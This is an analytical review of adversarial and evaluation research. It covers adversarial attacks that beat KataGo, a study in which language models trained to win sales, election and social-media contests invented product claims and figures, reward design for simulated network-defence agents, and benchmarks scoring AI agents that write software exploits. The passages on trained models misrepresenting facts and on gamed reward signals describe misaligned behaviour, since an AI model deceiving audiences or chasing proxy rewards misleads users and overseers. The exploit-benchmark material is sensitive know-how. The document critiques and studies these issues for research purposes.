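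The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules in use, a few of the attacker's stones inside KataGo's territory could stop that territory from counting. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them, so these wins depended partly on the scoring rule. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

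They trained another attacker against this protected version, and it found a weakness unrelated to scoring. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The ring attack beat the original KataGo in 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo already plays well above the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, when a single move can take over an hour on good consumer hardware.

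These attackers play Go so badly that amateurs beat them. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the game records and, without help from a program, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

Rating systems have no way to represent this. In the Elo system, which chess federations use, each player has a single number R, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference:

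$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

With a win rate of 97.3%, the attacker would have to be rated about 620 points above KataGo. KataGo is rated above every professional, so the attacker should almost never lose to an amateur. No set of ratings fits all of these results. A win rate describes one pair of players, while a rating summarizes a player's win rates against whichever opponents they happened to face. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the ring weakness, so its excellent average results gave no sign of how badly it performed in the worst case.

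KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a ring attack was under way. Against a version from May 2023 that searched 32 visits per move, the original attacker won none of 50 games. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new version, it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated this with later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was to blame. The ring attack, after retraining, succeeded against all of them:

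| Program | Visits per move | Games won by the ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Training on known attacks also still left KataGo vulnerable to new ones. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits. It used a trick unrelated to rings, in which KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones.

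The defences did make attacks harder. A new attacker beat the program from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that it is easy to block any one fixed attack but hard to defend against an opponent who keeps adapting. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, so a way to generate attacks with less computing power might eventually produce a program that is hard to beat.

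Their paper also had to define success for a defence. Asking for a program that nobody can beat would have been useless, because perfect play in Go is out of reach. They used three narrower criteria: that the program makes no losing blunder that a human would avoid, that an attacker who can beat it is expensive to train, and that the program can overcome its weaknesses by searching more. The second criterion makes the worst case testable by putting a budget on the opponent. If O_C is the set of opponents that somebody could train with computing power C, one can ask how

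$$J_C(\pi) = \min_{o \in O_C} J(\pi, o)$$

falls as C grows. As with any worst-case score, testing gives only an upper limit. But "a reliable attack costs at least a quarter of what the program cost" would be a far more informative claim than "the program wins 99% of its games", if someone could establish it.

How far these results apply outside Go is uncertain. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust system, because the programs are so strong and the opponent can only place stones or pass. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and that other training methods might do better, including one used in programs that beat professional poker players. Their attacker could also practice without limit against an opponent that never learned. Without retraining, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other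 Go programs.

### Sales, votes and likes

In sales and politics, customers and voters decide who wins, and a competitor can win by misleading them. In *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025), El and Zou tested what happens when developers train language models to win such contests. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. They based each one on a real text, such as the product description, and had instructions to stay faithful to it.

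GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters. Each character read two messages, wrote down some thoughts about them and chose one to buy, vote for or like. The characters came from short biographies, many evidently of fictional people, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages about the same text a, and the researchers keep the message m_y that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning that led to it. Training then makes the model more likely to produce that output, by minimising

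$$\mathcal{L}_{RFT} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi(m_y \mid a)]$$

where π(m_y | a) is the probability that the model gives to the preferred output. The second method, text feedback, keeps this term and adds another, which trains the model to predict what each of the 20 characters thought about the two messages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TFB} = \mathcal{L}_{RFT} - \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

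Here t_i is the written opinion of character i. An opinion such as "I liked the part about battery life" is meant to give more information than a vote alone.

Each trained model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new texts per task. The gains below are percentage points above 50%, the share of choices each side would get in an equal match. To look for harm, the researchers had GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question about every message, and the last two columns give the share of messages with a "yes". Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for rejection fine-tuning and the second for text feedback.

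| Task and model | Gain (points) | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 / 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3 / 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.4% / 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% / 7.2% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | Populism | 26.7% | 30.0% / 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% / 6.4% |
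| Elections, Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | Populism | 23.0% | 24.5% / 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% / 4.8% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | Unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.7% / 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 6.6% / 5.5% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | Unsafe encouragement | 1.0% | 1.2% / 1.4% |

The harm rose in nine of these ten rows. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, while the article reported at least 78 deaths. El and Zou call this trade-off "Moloch's bargain", in which models compete more successfully but become less aligned, and they warn of a race to the bottom.

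The abstract makes the pattern look clearer than it is by pairing results from different models or training methods. For sales, it pairs Llama's 6.3% gain after rejection fine-tuning with Llama's 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing after text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain with 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single model and method.

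Some of the increases are also tiny. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is a change from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. Across three runs of the check, the count for the untrained model alone ranged from 18 to 26, so the rise could easily be noise. The evidence that Qwen's disinformation on social media increased is much stronger. The count went from about 17 posts to about 49, with hardly any variation between runs.

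It is also unclear how often misbehaviour caused the gains. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half after rejection fine-tuning, yet its sales barely changed. On social media, Llama became more popular while its disinformation fell.

Much depends on the questions GPT-4o answered. For disinformation, it checked whether the message contained any number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source text. GPT-4o can answer this fairly reliably, but the question has poor coverage because it counts harmless invented figures as disinformation and misses lies without numbers. For populism, GPT-4o checked for charged phrases such as "take back", which a candidate may really use. El and Zou accept that populism can reflect genuine public feeling but still treat it as a sign of misalignment.

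They compared GPT-4o's answers with human labels on 20 messages for each question. Agreement was good except on unsafe encouragement, where GPT-4o missed four of the ten cases that people had marked. But ten harmless messages per question are too few to measure rare false alarms. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of honest sales pitches, a sample of ten would show no false alarm about 90% of the time, yet those errors could account for all of the misrepresentation found in the untrained Qwen.

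In the sales task, people preferred the trained model about as often as the simulated audience did. The researchers showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions, one by the untrained Llama and one by Llama after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% in the simulation. The significance test treated all 925 choices as independent, although the same people and products appeared many times, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. The participants also didn't buy anything. A real customer who is promised a silicone case and receives something else can return it and leave a bad review, and the researchers agree that real users might punish invented claims.

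The results changed when the researchers used a different simulated audience, defined by age, sex, education, income and whether a person lived in a city. The models still won more often after training, and in most cases by more than before. Averaged over both models and both methods, populism rose by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%, but disinformation in elections didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. As in Go, results against one set of opponents or judges didn't fully carry over to another.

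The prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source, but following it didn't affect the reward, so a misleading message that won counted as much as an honest one. A developer could count only wins by messages that also passed a truthfulness check. El and Zou suggest using such checks during training but note that no set of checks covers every kind of misbehaviour. Training would then reward any false claim that the check missed. The sales figures would still show which pitch sold more, but not whether it was honest or would sell as well to different customers or against a better competitor.

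## Training agents to defend a computer network

A network defender never wins for good, because the attacker can always try again. Engineers who train defenders by reinforcement learning therefore reward or penalise them at each turn, which requires deciding in advance how bad each possible event is. If the engineers get this wrong, the defender may protect the wrong machines, and the mistake may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

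### The CAGE 2 network

Much of this research uses CybORG, a program that simulates a company's computer network. Its most popular scenario, CAGE 2, comes from a 2022 competition for autonomous defenders. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the network as belonging to a factory, with 13 machines in three parts separated by firewalls. The first part has five user hosts, the computers that employees work on. The second has three enterprise servers and the defender's machine. The third has three operational hosts and the operational server, which the factory needs to keep running. An attacker on a user host can reach the third part only by going through the second.

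A game lasts a fixed number of turns, often 100, and both sides act in every turn. The attacker starts with access to one user host, and the defender can't remove that access. From there the attacker can scan for other machines, break into them, raise its access from ordinary user to administrator, and finally disrupt the operational server. CAGE 2 comes with two scripted attackers. "B-line" knows the network's layout and heads almost straight for the operational server, while "Meander" doesn't and explores each part of the network before moving on.

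The defender can monitor the network, analyse a machine, remove an attacker who doesn't yet have administrator access, restore a machine to its original state, or set up a decoy. A decoy is a fake service, and any attack on it fails and reveals the attacker. The defender has 145 options, counting every combination of action and target. Some actions fail at random. The defender sees only four bits about each machine. Two bits show whether someone has scanned or exploited the machine, and two show what level of access the attacker seems to have.

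### The standard reward

The standard reward in CAGE 2 consists only of penalties, so the best possible score is zero.

| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Attacker has administrator access to a user host or operational host | 0.1 per host per turn |
| Attacker has administrator access to an enterprise server or the operational server | 1 per server per turn |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 each time |
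| Defender restores any machine | 1 each time |

The penalty for restoring exists because it interrupts the work of whoever is using the machine. Let H be the number of hosts the attacker controls apart from its foothold, and S the number of servers. Let B be 1 if the defender restores a machine that turn and D be 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server, and let both be 0 otherwise. The reward for the turn is then

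$$r = -0.1H - S - B - 10D$$

These numbers have consequences that their designers may not have intended. Suppose an attacker has administrator access to a user host, k turns remain, and the attacker won't use this host to spread any further. Leaving the host alone costs 0.1 a turn, while restoring it costs 1 once. Leaving it alone is cheaper if

$$0.1k < 1, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad k < 10.$$

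The "remove" action carries no penalty of its own, but it doesn't help because it stops working once the attacker is an administrator, which is also when the penalty for the attacker's access starts. On a server, restoring leads to a smaller total penalty than leaving the attacker in place whenever more than one turn remains.

The result changes if the attacker can spread. If q is the chance that leaving the host alone leads to one extra disruption of the operational server, the expected penalty for leaving it rises to 0.1k + 10q. With five turns left, leaving it alone has the lower expected penalty only if q is below 5%.

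A network owner might agree to wait until the evening if someone is using the computer and it holds nothing important. But the owner would want to know what is on the computer, and the reward deducts the same 0.1 for a spare laptop as for one that holds the payroll. An agent can also ignore an infection on turn 95 because the simulation ends on turn 100, whereas a real network is still there the next day. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that fixed-length games bias agents towards short-term wins for this reason.

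Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) also point out in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that an infected operational host brings no larger a penalty than an infected user host, though it puts the attacker much closer to the operational server. They suspect that the penalty for restoring hosts leads agents to neglect user hosts, even though the attacker has to pass through those hosts to reach anything more valuable.

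Training can fail even when the reward matches the goal. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) divided all the penalties by ten. This doesn't change how policies rank, so the best policy stays the same. Yet against Meander, the average score over 100 turns, measured with the original penalties, fell from −17.0 to −43.7. The smaller penalties probably gave the learning algorithm too weak a signal. Against B-line, the same change slowed learning but made almost no difference to the final score.

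### Sparse and dense rewards in a simpler network

The standard CAGE 2 reward is dense. A sparse alternative would reward the defender only when the network is clean. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) compared the two approaches in Yawning Titan, a much simpler simulator. Each network was a line of 2 to 50 machines, called nodes. The attacker entered at a fixed node and spread from there. It attacked in 90% of turns, and its attacks never failed. The defender could scan the network or restore a node, and in some experiments it could also place decoys.

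The researchers couldn't compare the agents by their rewards, because each group had a different reward function. They also noticed that a reward calculated once per turn can miss an attack entirely. If the attacker takes a node and the defender restores it before the turn ends, the simulator counts no compromised nodes. They therefore introduced a "ground-truth score", which also looks at the network in the middle of each turn. In the version from 2026, the score for turn t is

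$$\text{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max(m_t^{\text{intra}},\, m_t^{\text{end}})$$

where the two numbers are how many nodes the attacker holds midway through the turn and at its end. If it holds three nodes midway and two at the end, the score is 3. Lower scores are better. When the attacker moves first, no defender can average below 0.9, because the attacker takes at least one node in 90% of turns. Some agents earned the maximum reward of 100 in such games, as if no attack had ever succeeded.

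The 2025 experiments compared three rewards. The sparse positive reward gave 1 point for every turn that ended with no compromised nodes. The sparse negative reward took away 1 point for every turn that ended with all nodes compromised. The dense reward took away 1 point per compromised node. The researchers trained 25 agents for each combination of reward, network size, turn order and set of actions. These are the average ground-truth scores with 50 nodes:

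| Who moves first | Decoys | Sparse positive | Sparse negative | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | No | 0.90 | 19.72 | 7.68 |
| Attacker | Yes | 0.90 | 22.84 | 12.53 |
| Defender | No | 12.68 | 26.48 | 8.30 |
| Defender | Yes | 1.36 | 24.33 | 8.42 |

The sparse positive reward did best in three of the four settings, and when the attacker moved first it produced the best possible score at every network size. It worked because it wasn't very sparse in practice. Every game started with a clean network, so an untrained agent earned points at the start and could soon learn which actions let it keep earning them.

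That advantage disappeared in the third row. If the defender moves first and has no decoys, the attacker moves last, so a turn can end with a clean network only if the attacker happens to do nothing. Points became rare, and the dense reward did better in networks of 10, 20 and 50 nodes.

The sparse negative reward failed because it was a poor description of the goal. An attacker could hold 49 of 50 nodes without the defender losing any points. In one group of experiments, agents with this reward lost almost no points, though the attacker held an average of 9.3 nodes in networks that averaged 17.4. Even with a better description of disaster, an agent would get less and less information about how to improve further, because disasters would become rarer as it improved.

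The dense reward had a different problem. When the attacker moved first, it was harder to learn from than the sparse positive reward. In this setting, a policy that ends every turn with a clean network gets the best possible score under both rewards, but agents trained with the dense reward rarely found such a policy. Their results therefore don't show that the dense reward misstated the goal.

### Five rewards and random timing

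The 2026 experiments kept these results and added two rewards, a random turn order, and a more realistic network. With random turns, the attacker sometimes acts twice before the defender can respond. The table gives average ground-truth scores with decoys available, first across all network sizes and turn orders, then for the hardest case.

| Reward | Points per turn | All settings | 50 nodes, random order |
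|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no nodes are compromised | 2.69 | 26.98 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if all nodes are compromised | 10.29 | 33.10 |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | 2.00 | 18.04 |
| Dense | −1 per compromised node | 6.29 | 32.39 |
| Dense with action costs | As above, with −0.5 for restoring, −0.25 for a decoy and −0.1 for doing nothing | 6.21 | 31.44 |

Rewarding agents for a clean network worked best overall, but every group did worse with random timing, and even the best group lost an average of 18 of the 50 nodes. Training often failed to find good defences. The best single agents with the sparse positive and the positive-negative reward lost an average of only 0.94 nodes, while no agent with any of the other three rewards averaged below 27.

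Bates and colleagues also tested whether the difference came from using positive numbers. They subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that a clean network scored 0 and anything else scored -1, and agents in a 10-node network did about as well as before. A dense reward of 1 point per clean node did about as badly as the dense penalty. This suggests that rewarding only a fully clean network mattered more than whether the numbers were positive or negative.

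The results depended partly on the learning algorithm, which was PPO in most of the experiments. With DQN, the rewards for a clean network again did best on average, but the plain dense reward did best when the defender moved first.

### What the ground-truth score leaves out

The ground-truth score is also a proxy. It counts compromised machines but doesn't measure how important they are or how much the defence disrupts their users. When the attacker moved first in Yawning Titan, agents trained with the sparse positive reward got the best possible score, and they restored a machine in all 100 turns of every game. If restoring a machine took it out of service for one turn, as it does in CAGE 2, some machine would always have been out of use.

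MiniCAGE is a faster version of CAGE 2 with some bugs fixed. Its experiments are more informative because the machines in its network have different roles. The agents below defended against B-line for 100 turns.

| Average per game, unless stated | Sparse positive | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth score per turn | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| The same, worst 5% of cases | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Machines restored | 66 | 86 |
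| Times the attacker became administrator on user hosts | 20.6 | 4.2 |
| The same, on enterprise machines | 1.3 | 21.8 |
| The same, on the operational server | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Agents with the standard reward used most of their restores on enterprise machines, as one would expect from its penalties. Agents with the sparse reward mostly restored user hosts and kept the attacker there. They also restored fewer machines overall, although their reward did not discourage restoring. Bates and colleagues conclude that the sparse policy better fits the aims of network security.

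That conclusion depends on what the owner cares about. The sparse agents allowed about nine times as many disruptions of the operational server, the one event that could stop the factory. They also did worse in the worst 5% of cases, so the lower risk they showed in Yawning Titan didn't carry over. Agents with the positive-negative reward lost a point for each disruption but still allowed 2.56 per game.

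The researchers suggest that more tuning might reduce the disruptions. They also suspect that agents with the standard reward protect the operational server by sacrificing enterprise machines and keeping the attacker stuck near its target, a strategy they call untenable in a real network. An owner who cares only about the production line might still prefer it. We can't tell which strategy is better from the average ground-truth scores, 1.29 and 1.41, because they count a laptop and the operational server equally.

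### The case for dense rewards

Dense rewards are most useful in long tasks, where an agent is unlikely to reach the goal by accident. These simulators avoid that problem because each game starts with a clean or nearly clean network. If the defender arrived after an intruder had spent months taking over machines, and was rewarded only for a clean network, it would earn nothing until it had cleaned the last machine. A dense reward would give it credit for each machine it cleaned. Bates and colleagues accept that their result may not hold for tasks that don't begin in the goal state.

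Dense rewards can also build in expert knowledge. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated network of 15 hosts in which experts had scored each stage of an attack. Finding out which hosts were online was worth 1 point to the attacker, moving to another host 10, gaining higher privileges 20 and doing the intended damage 50. A defender whose reward includes these scores learns that an early stage matters without going through the whole attack many times.

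But experts have to choose all these numbers, and the work gets harder as networks grow. Mukherjee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, to adapt the experts' tables to different styles of attack and defence. They report that agents trained with the resulting rewards can defend effectively.

The numbers it proposed also show that a single word can hide a large change in what the defender is rewarded for. In the experts' table, the defender lost 20 points for placing a decoy. When the researchers asked for a more "proactive" defender, one of the new tables gave it 20 points for each decoy, plus 2 more on every later turn. Such a defender could earn points by placing decoys even if they never caught anyone, much as the boat in Coast Runners earned points without finishing the race.

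In principle, the potential-based rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell would speed up learning without changing the best policy. But they require a function that assigns a number to each state of the network, and the defender sees only part of that state. Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can construct a suitable function under those conditions.

### Advice for building simulators

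Hicks and colleagues based their guidance on a workshop in November 2025 with 25 experts from universities, companies and government. They recommend sparse rewards that an agent can feasibly reach, and suggest training on small networks before larger ones. Their guidance isn't independent support for the experiments above, since Hicks and Bates worked on both and the guidance cites those experiments.

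Much of the other advice is about checking success without relying on the reward. Hicks and colleagues note that an agent's average reward shows only how well it has learned to collect that reward. They recommend also recording which machines the attacker reached, how often and by what kind of attack, and where the defender was most active. Before they start, builders should specify what the network's users need, and then simulate those users. Without simulated users, an agent may learn to keep attackers out by blocking all traffic, including legitimate traffic.

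The defender should also receive only the information that real monitoring tools could provide. Some simulators give the agent a list of the machines the attacker controls, and a policy that depends on this list is useless on networks where it isn't available.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists often divide their goal into three parts. Confidentiality means outsiders can't read the data, integrity means they can't change it, and availability means legitimate users can reach it. The right balance among these may shift during an attack, but a trained agent's priorities are set during training.

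Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, tried to change an agent's priorities after training. They used a version of CAGE 2 with 16 machines, including an authentication server, a database server and a front-end server. They deliberately left these three out of the reward, so the trained agent had no reason to protect them. They then combined its policy with a second one that favours actions protecting the chosen servers:

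$$\pi(a \mid o) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{RL}(a \mid o) + \alpha\,\pi_{align}(a \mid o)$$

Here o is what the defender observes and π(a | o) is the probability that it takes action a. With α = 0 the agent behaves as trained, with α = 1 it follows only the second policy, and with α = 0.5 it follows each policy about half the time. An adaptive version sets α to 1 when it detects that an attack has hit one of the chosen servers, and to 0 otherwise. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents from scratch with a bonus for protecting those servers.

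The next table shows the results when the aim was confidentiality and a Meander-type attacker targeted the three servers. "Aligned actions" is the share of turns in which the agent's action served the chosen aim. "Resilience drop" is a weighted measure of damage to the three servers, with a weight of 0.6 on confidentiality and 0.2 on each of the other aims.

| Defender | Aligned actions | CAGE reward over 200 turns | Resilience drop |
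|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | 0 | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| As trained | 0 | −588 | 0.61 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.53 | −991 | 0.29 |
| α = 1 | 1.00 | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive | 0.52 | −970 | 0.28 |
| Trained with a large bonus | 0.90 | −723 | 0.27 |

Setting α to 0.5 cut the damage to the three servers by about half but did moderate harm to the rest of the network. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 hardly reduced the damage further and left the rest of the network worse off than if the defender had only watched. The share of aligned actions doesn't show this, because it nearly doubled. In the terms military planners adopted after Vietnam, that share is a measure of performance, while the resilience drop is closer to a measure of effectiveness.

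The agent trained with a bonus did best here, but it needs retraining whenever priorities change, and the method failed in larger networks. When the aim was availability, its share of aligned actions fell from 0.89 with 16 machines to 0.06 with 46. The adaptive agent's share stayed at about 0.5, but with 46 machines its CAGE reward was −11,206, lower than the −8,343 of a defender that only monitored. Restoring machines can explain at most 400 points of that gap, one for each turn, so the attacker must have done more damage elsewhere in the network.

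The experiment is weaker evidence about conflicts between confidentiality, integrity and availability than its framing suggests. In the damage formula, the three aims differ only in which servers they cover. Confidentiality covers the authentication and database servers, integrity the authentication and front-end servers, and availability all three. An agent told to protect availability therefore also protected confidentiality, and had a much lower resilience drop (0.08 for the adaptive version) than one told to protect confidentiality. The formula can't represent the harder case in which a defender has to take a database offline to stop someone from copying it. The researchers mainly measured a trade-off between the three servers and everything else.

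### Small networks and scripted attackers

All these results come from simulations of at most 61 machines. Calculating the ground-truth score also requires the simulator's complete record of who controls what, which the owner of a real network doesn't have. Success in a simulator can also depend on its bugs. In their 2023 study, Bates and colleagues retrained the winning CAGE 2 agent after two bug fixes, and its average score against B-line over 100 turns fell from −13.8 to −16.0. Hicks and colleagues cite a British defence project that had some success moving defenders to real machines, after a lot of engineering work.

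The attackers are a bigger limitation, because most of them follow a script. Foley and colleagues found that B-line and Meander can be told apart within four turns, since only Meander scans two different hosts that early. Their defender uses this difference to identify the attacker, then hands control to an agent trained against that script. This is a sensible way to win the competition, but a real attacker could scan a second host just to trigger the wrong defence.

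Mujtaba and colleagues tested their agents against attackers they hadn't met in training, and the adaptive version held up fairly well. But those attackers were also scripted, and none learned from the defender's behaviour. KataGo, too, looked almost unbeatable until researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat it. Hicks and colleagues recommend training attackers and defenders against each other where feasible, so that the defender meets a wider range of strategies before anyone relies on it.

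## Judging whether a cyberattack succeeded: flags, steps and judges

The attackers in those simulations mostly followed scripts. Language models can now plan and carry out attacks themselves, and researchers who test them have to decide when an attack counts as a success. Testers can choose in advance what the attacker has to obtain, which seems to make an attack easier to score than a defence, but a model may obtain it without doing what they wanted to measure.

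### What a captured flag shows

The usual way to judge whether an attack succeeded comes from "capture the flag" competitions, in which people practise breaking into deliberately weak computers. The tester hides a secret string of characters, called a flag, where the AI system should be able to reach it only if its attack succeeds. The tester then scores the attempt by comparing the string the system submits with the flag, which requires no judgement. A long random flag is practically impossible to guess, and a model can't have memorised it if every run uses a new one.

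But the flag proves that the attack worked only if the test has no other way to the flag. In the notation of the coverage test, the tester relies on

$$\{\text{flag submitted},\ \text{no other route to the flag}\} \models \text{the attack worked}$$

and the second item on the left is an assumption about the test environment. It is false if, for example, somebody left a copy of the flag in a place that the system can read.

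In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (May 2026) treat capturing the flag as necessary but not sufficient. Their benchmark has 898 tasks built from real flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. In each task, an AI agent receives the source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must then turn the flaw into a working exploit, which here means running code with privileges it shouldn't have. Only such code should be able to read the flag.

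An agent can do all of this by exploiting a flaw other than the one it was given. Real software often has several flaws, and some are easier to exploit than the one in the task. The model may also know about old flaws from its training data. The researchers therefore ask a second question, which is whether the exploit used the given flaw. Another AI agent acts as the judge and answers this after reading the full record of the run and the files the first agent produced. A run counts as a success only if the first agent captured the flag and the judge answers yes.

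### How often the two answers differ

Across seven models, the judge rejected 206 of the 575 captured flags, more than a third. The agents had two hours per task, and the researchers had switched off the software's standard defences.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Successes as share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
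| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

The second question changes the comparison between models. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 16 flags but by 37 successes. GLM-5.1 captured more flags than Claude Opus 4.7 but had fewer successes.

The researchers read some of the rejected runs. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw near the one it was studying and switched to it. More rarely, it concluded that the given flaw was useless and looked for a new one elsewhere in the program.

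A rejected run is still a real break-in, and Wang and colleagues call such runs an important sign of capability. They reject these runs to compare agents on the same flaw, and because a defender may want to know how dangerous a particular flaw is. The flags are the better measure for someone who wants to know what a model could do to a computer. The benchmark publishes both numbers, which is better than making the reader accept one definition of success.

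### How reliable the judge is

The researchers used two judges, one running on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.6. To test the judges, two of the researchers read 59 runs that had captured a flag and independently decided whether each exploit used the given flaw. They couldn't decide about one run and dropped it. Of the other 58, they marked 30 "yes" and 28 "no". The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with them on all 58 and the Claude judge on 56.

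Some agreement would occur by luck, so the paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the judge and humans agree, and p_e is the share expected if the judge kept its totals of yeses and noes but assigned them to cases at random. For the Claude judge, p_o is 0.966 and p_e is 0.502, so κ is 0.93. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

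These results are good, but the sample is small. A judge that was wrong 5% of the time would still get all 58 right about once in twenty tries. The Claude judge made two errors, both times accepting an exploit that used an unrelated flaw.

For five of the seven models, both judges scored every captured flag and people settled the disagreements. The judges agreed on 294 of these 313 runs. Anthropic ran the experiments on the other two models, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and only the Claude judge scored those runs. The top score therefore came from the more lenient judge alone, and Anthropic developed both that judge and the model it scored.

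This probably didn't change which model came first. The Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that should have failed, or 7%. If it made errors at that rate on Mythos Preview's runs, about 5 of the 157 successes would be false. With a sample of only 28, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 24%. Even then, Mythos Preview would have about 135 genuine successes, against 120 for GPT-5.5.

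### What the scores leave open

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17% of the total. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody has a working exploit for every task, so the number of solvable tasks is unknown. The study's runs, some of which lasted six hours, solved 239 different tasks between them, so at least that many are solvable. Mythos Preview's share of the solvable tasks is therefore between 17% and 66%.

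A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to skill. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it concluded that the flaw couldn't be exploited. Extra time helped some models more than others. With a six-hour limit, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

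The total does not show differences between kinds of software. On the Linux kernel tasks, GPT-5.5 had 22 successes and Mythos Preview had 12. The researchers regard these tasks as the hardest and as an especially important sign of advanced ability.

When the researchers switched the standard defences back on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. These tests ran under special access programmes that turn off the developers' safety filters. With OpenAI's filters on and the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any task.

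### Scoring discovery and exploitation separately

A combined verdict doesn't show where a failed attack went wrong. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) split the task into two parts and score each independently. The agent receives two compiled versions of a program, from before and after a security repair, but no source code or description of the flaw. It has to find what the repair fixed and then break into a machine that still runs the old version.

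To score the first part, the researchers run the agent's input on both versions. The input must cause the expected failure in the old version and none in the repaired one. An input that crashes both versions scores zero, because it evidently has little to do with the repair. The copies used for scoring contain extra error-detecting code, and the agent never has access to them.

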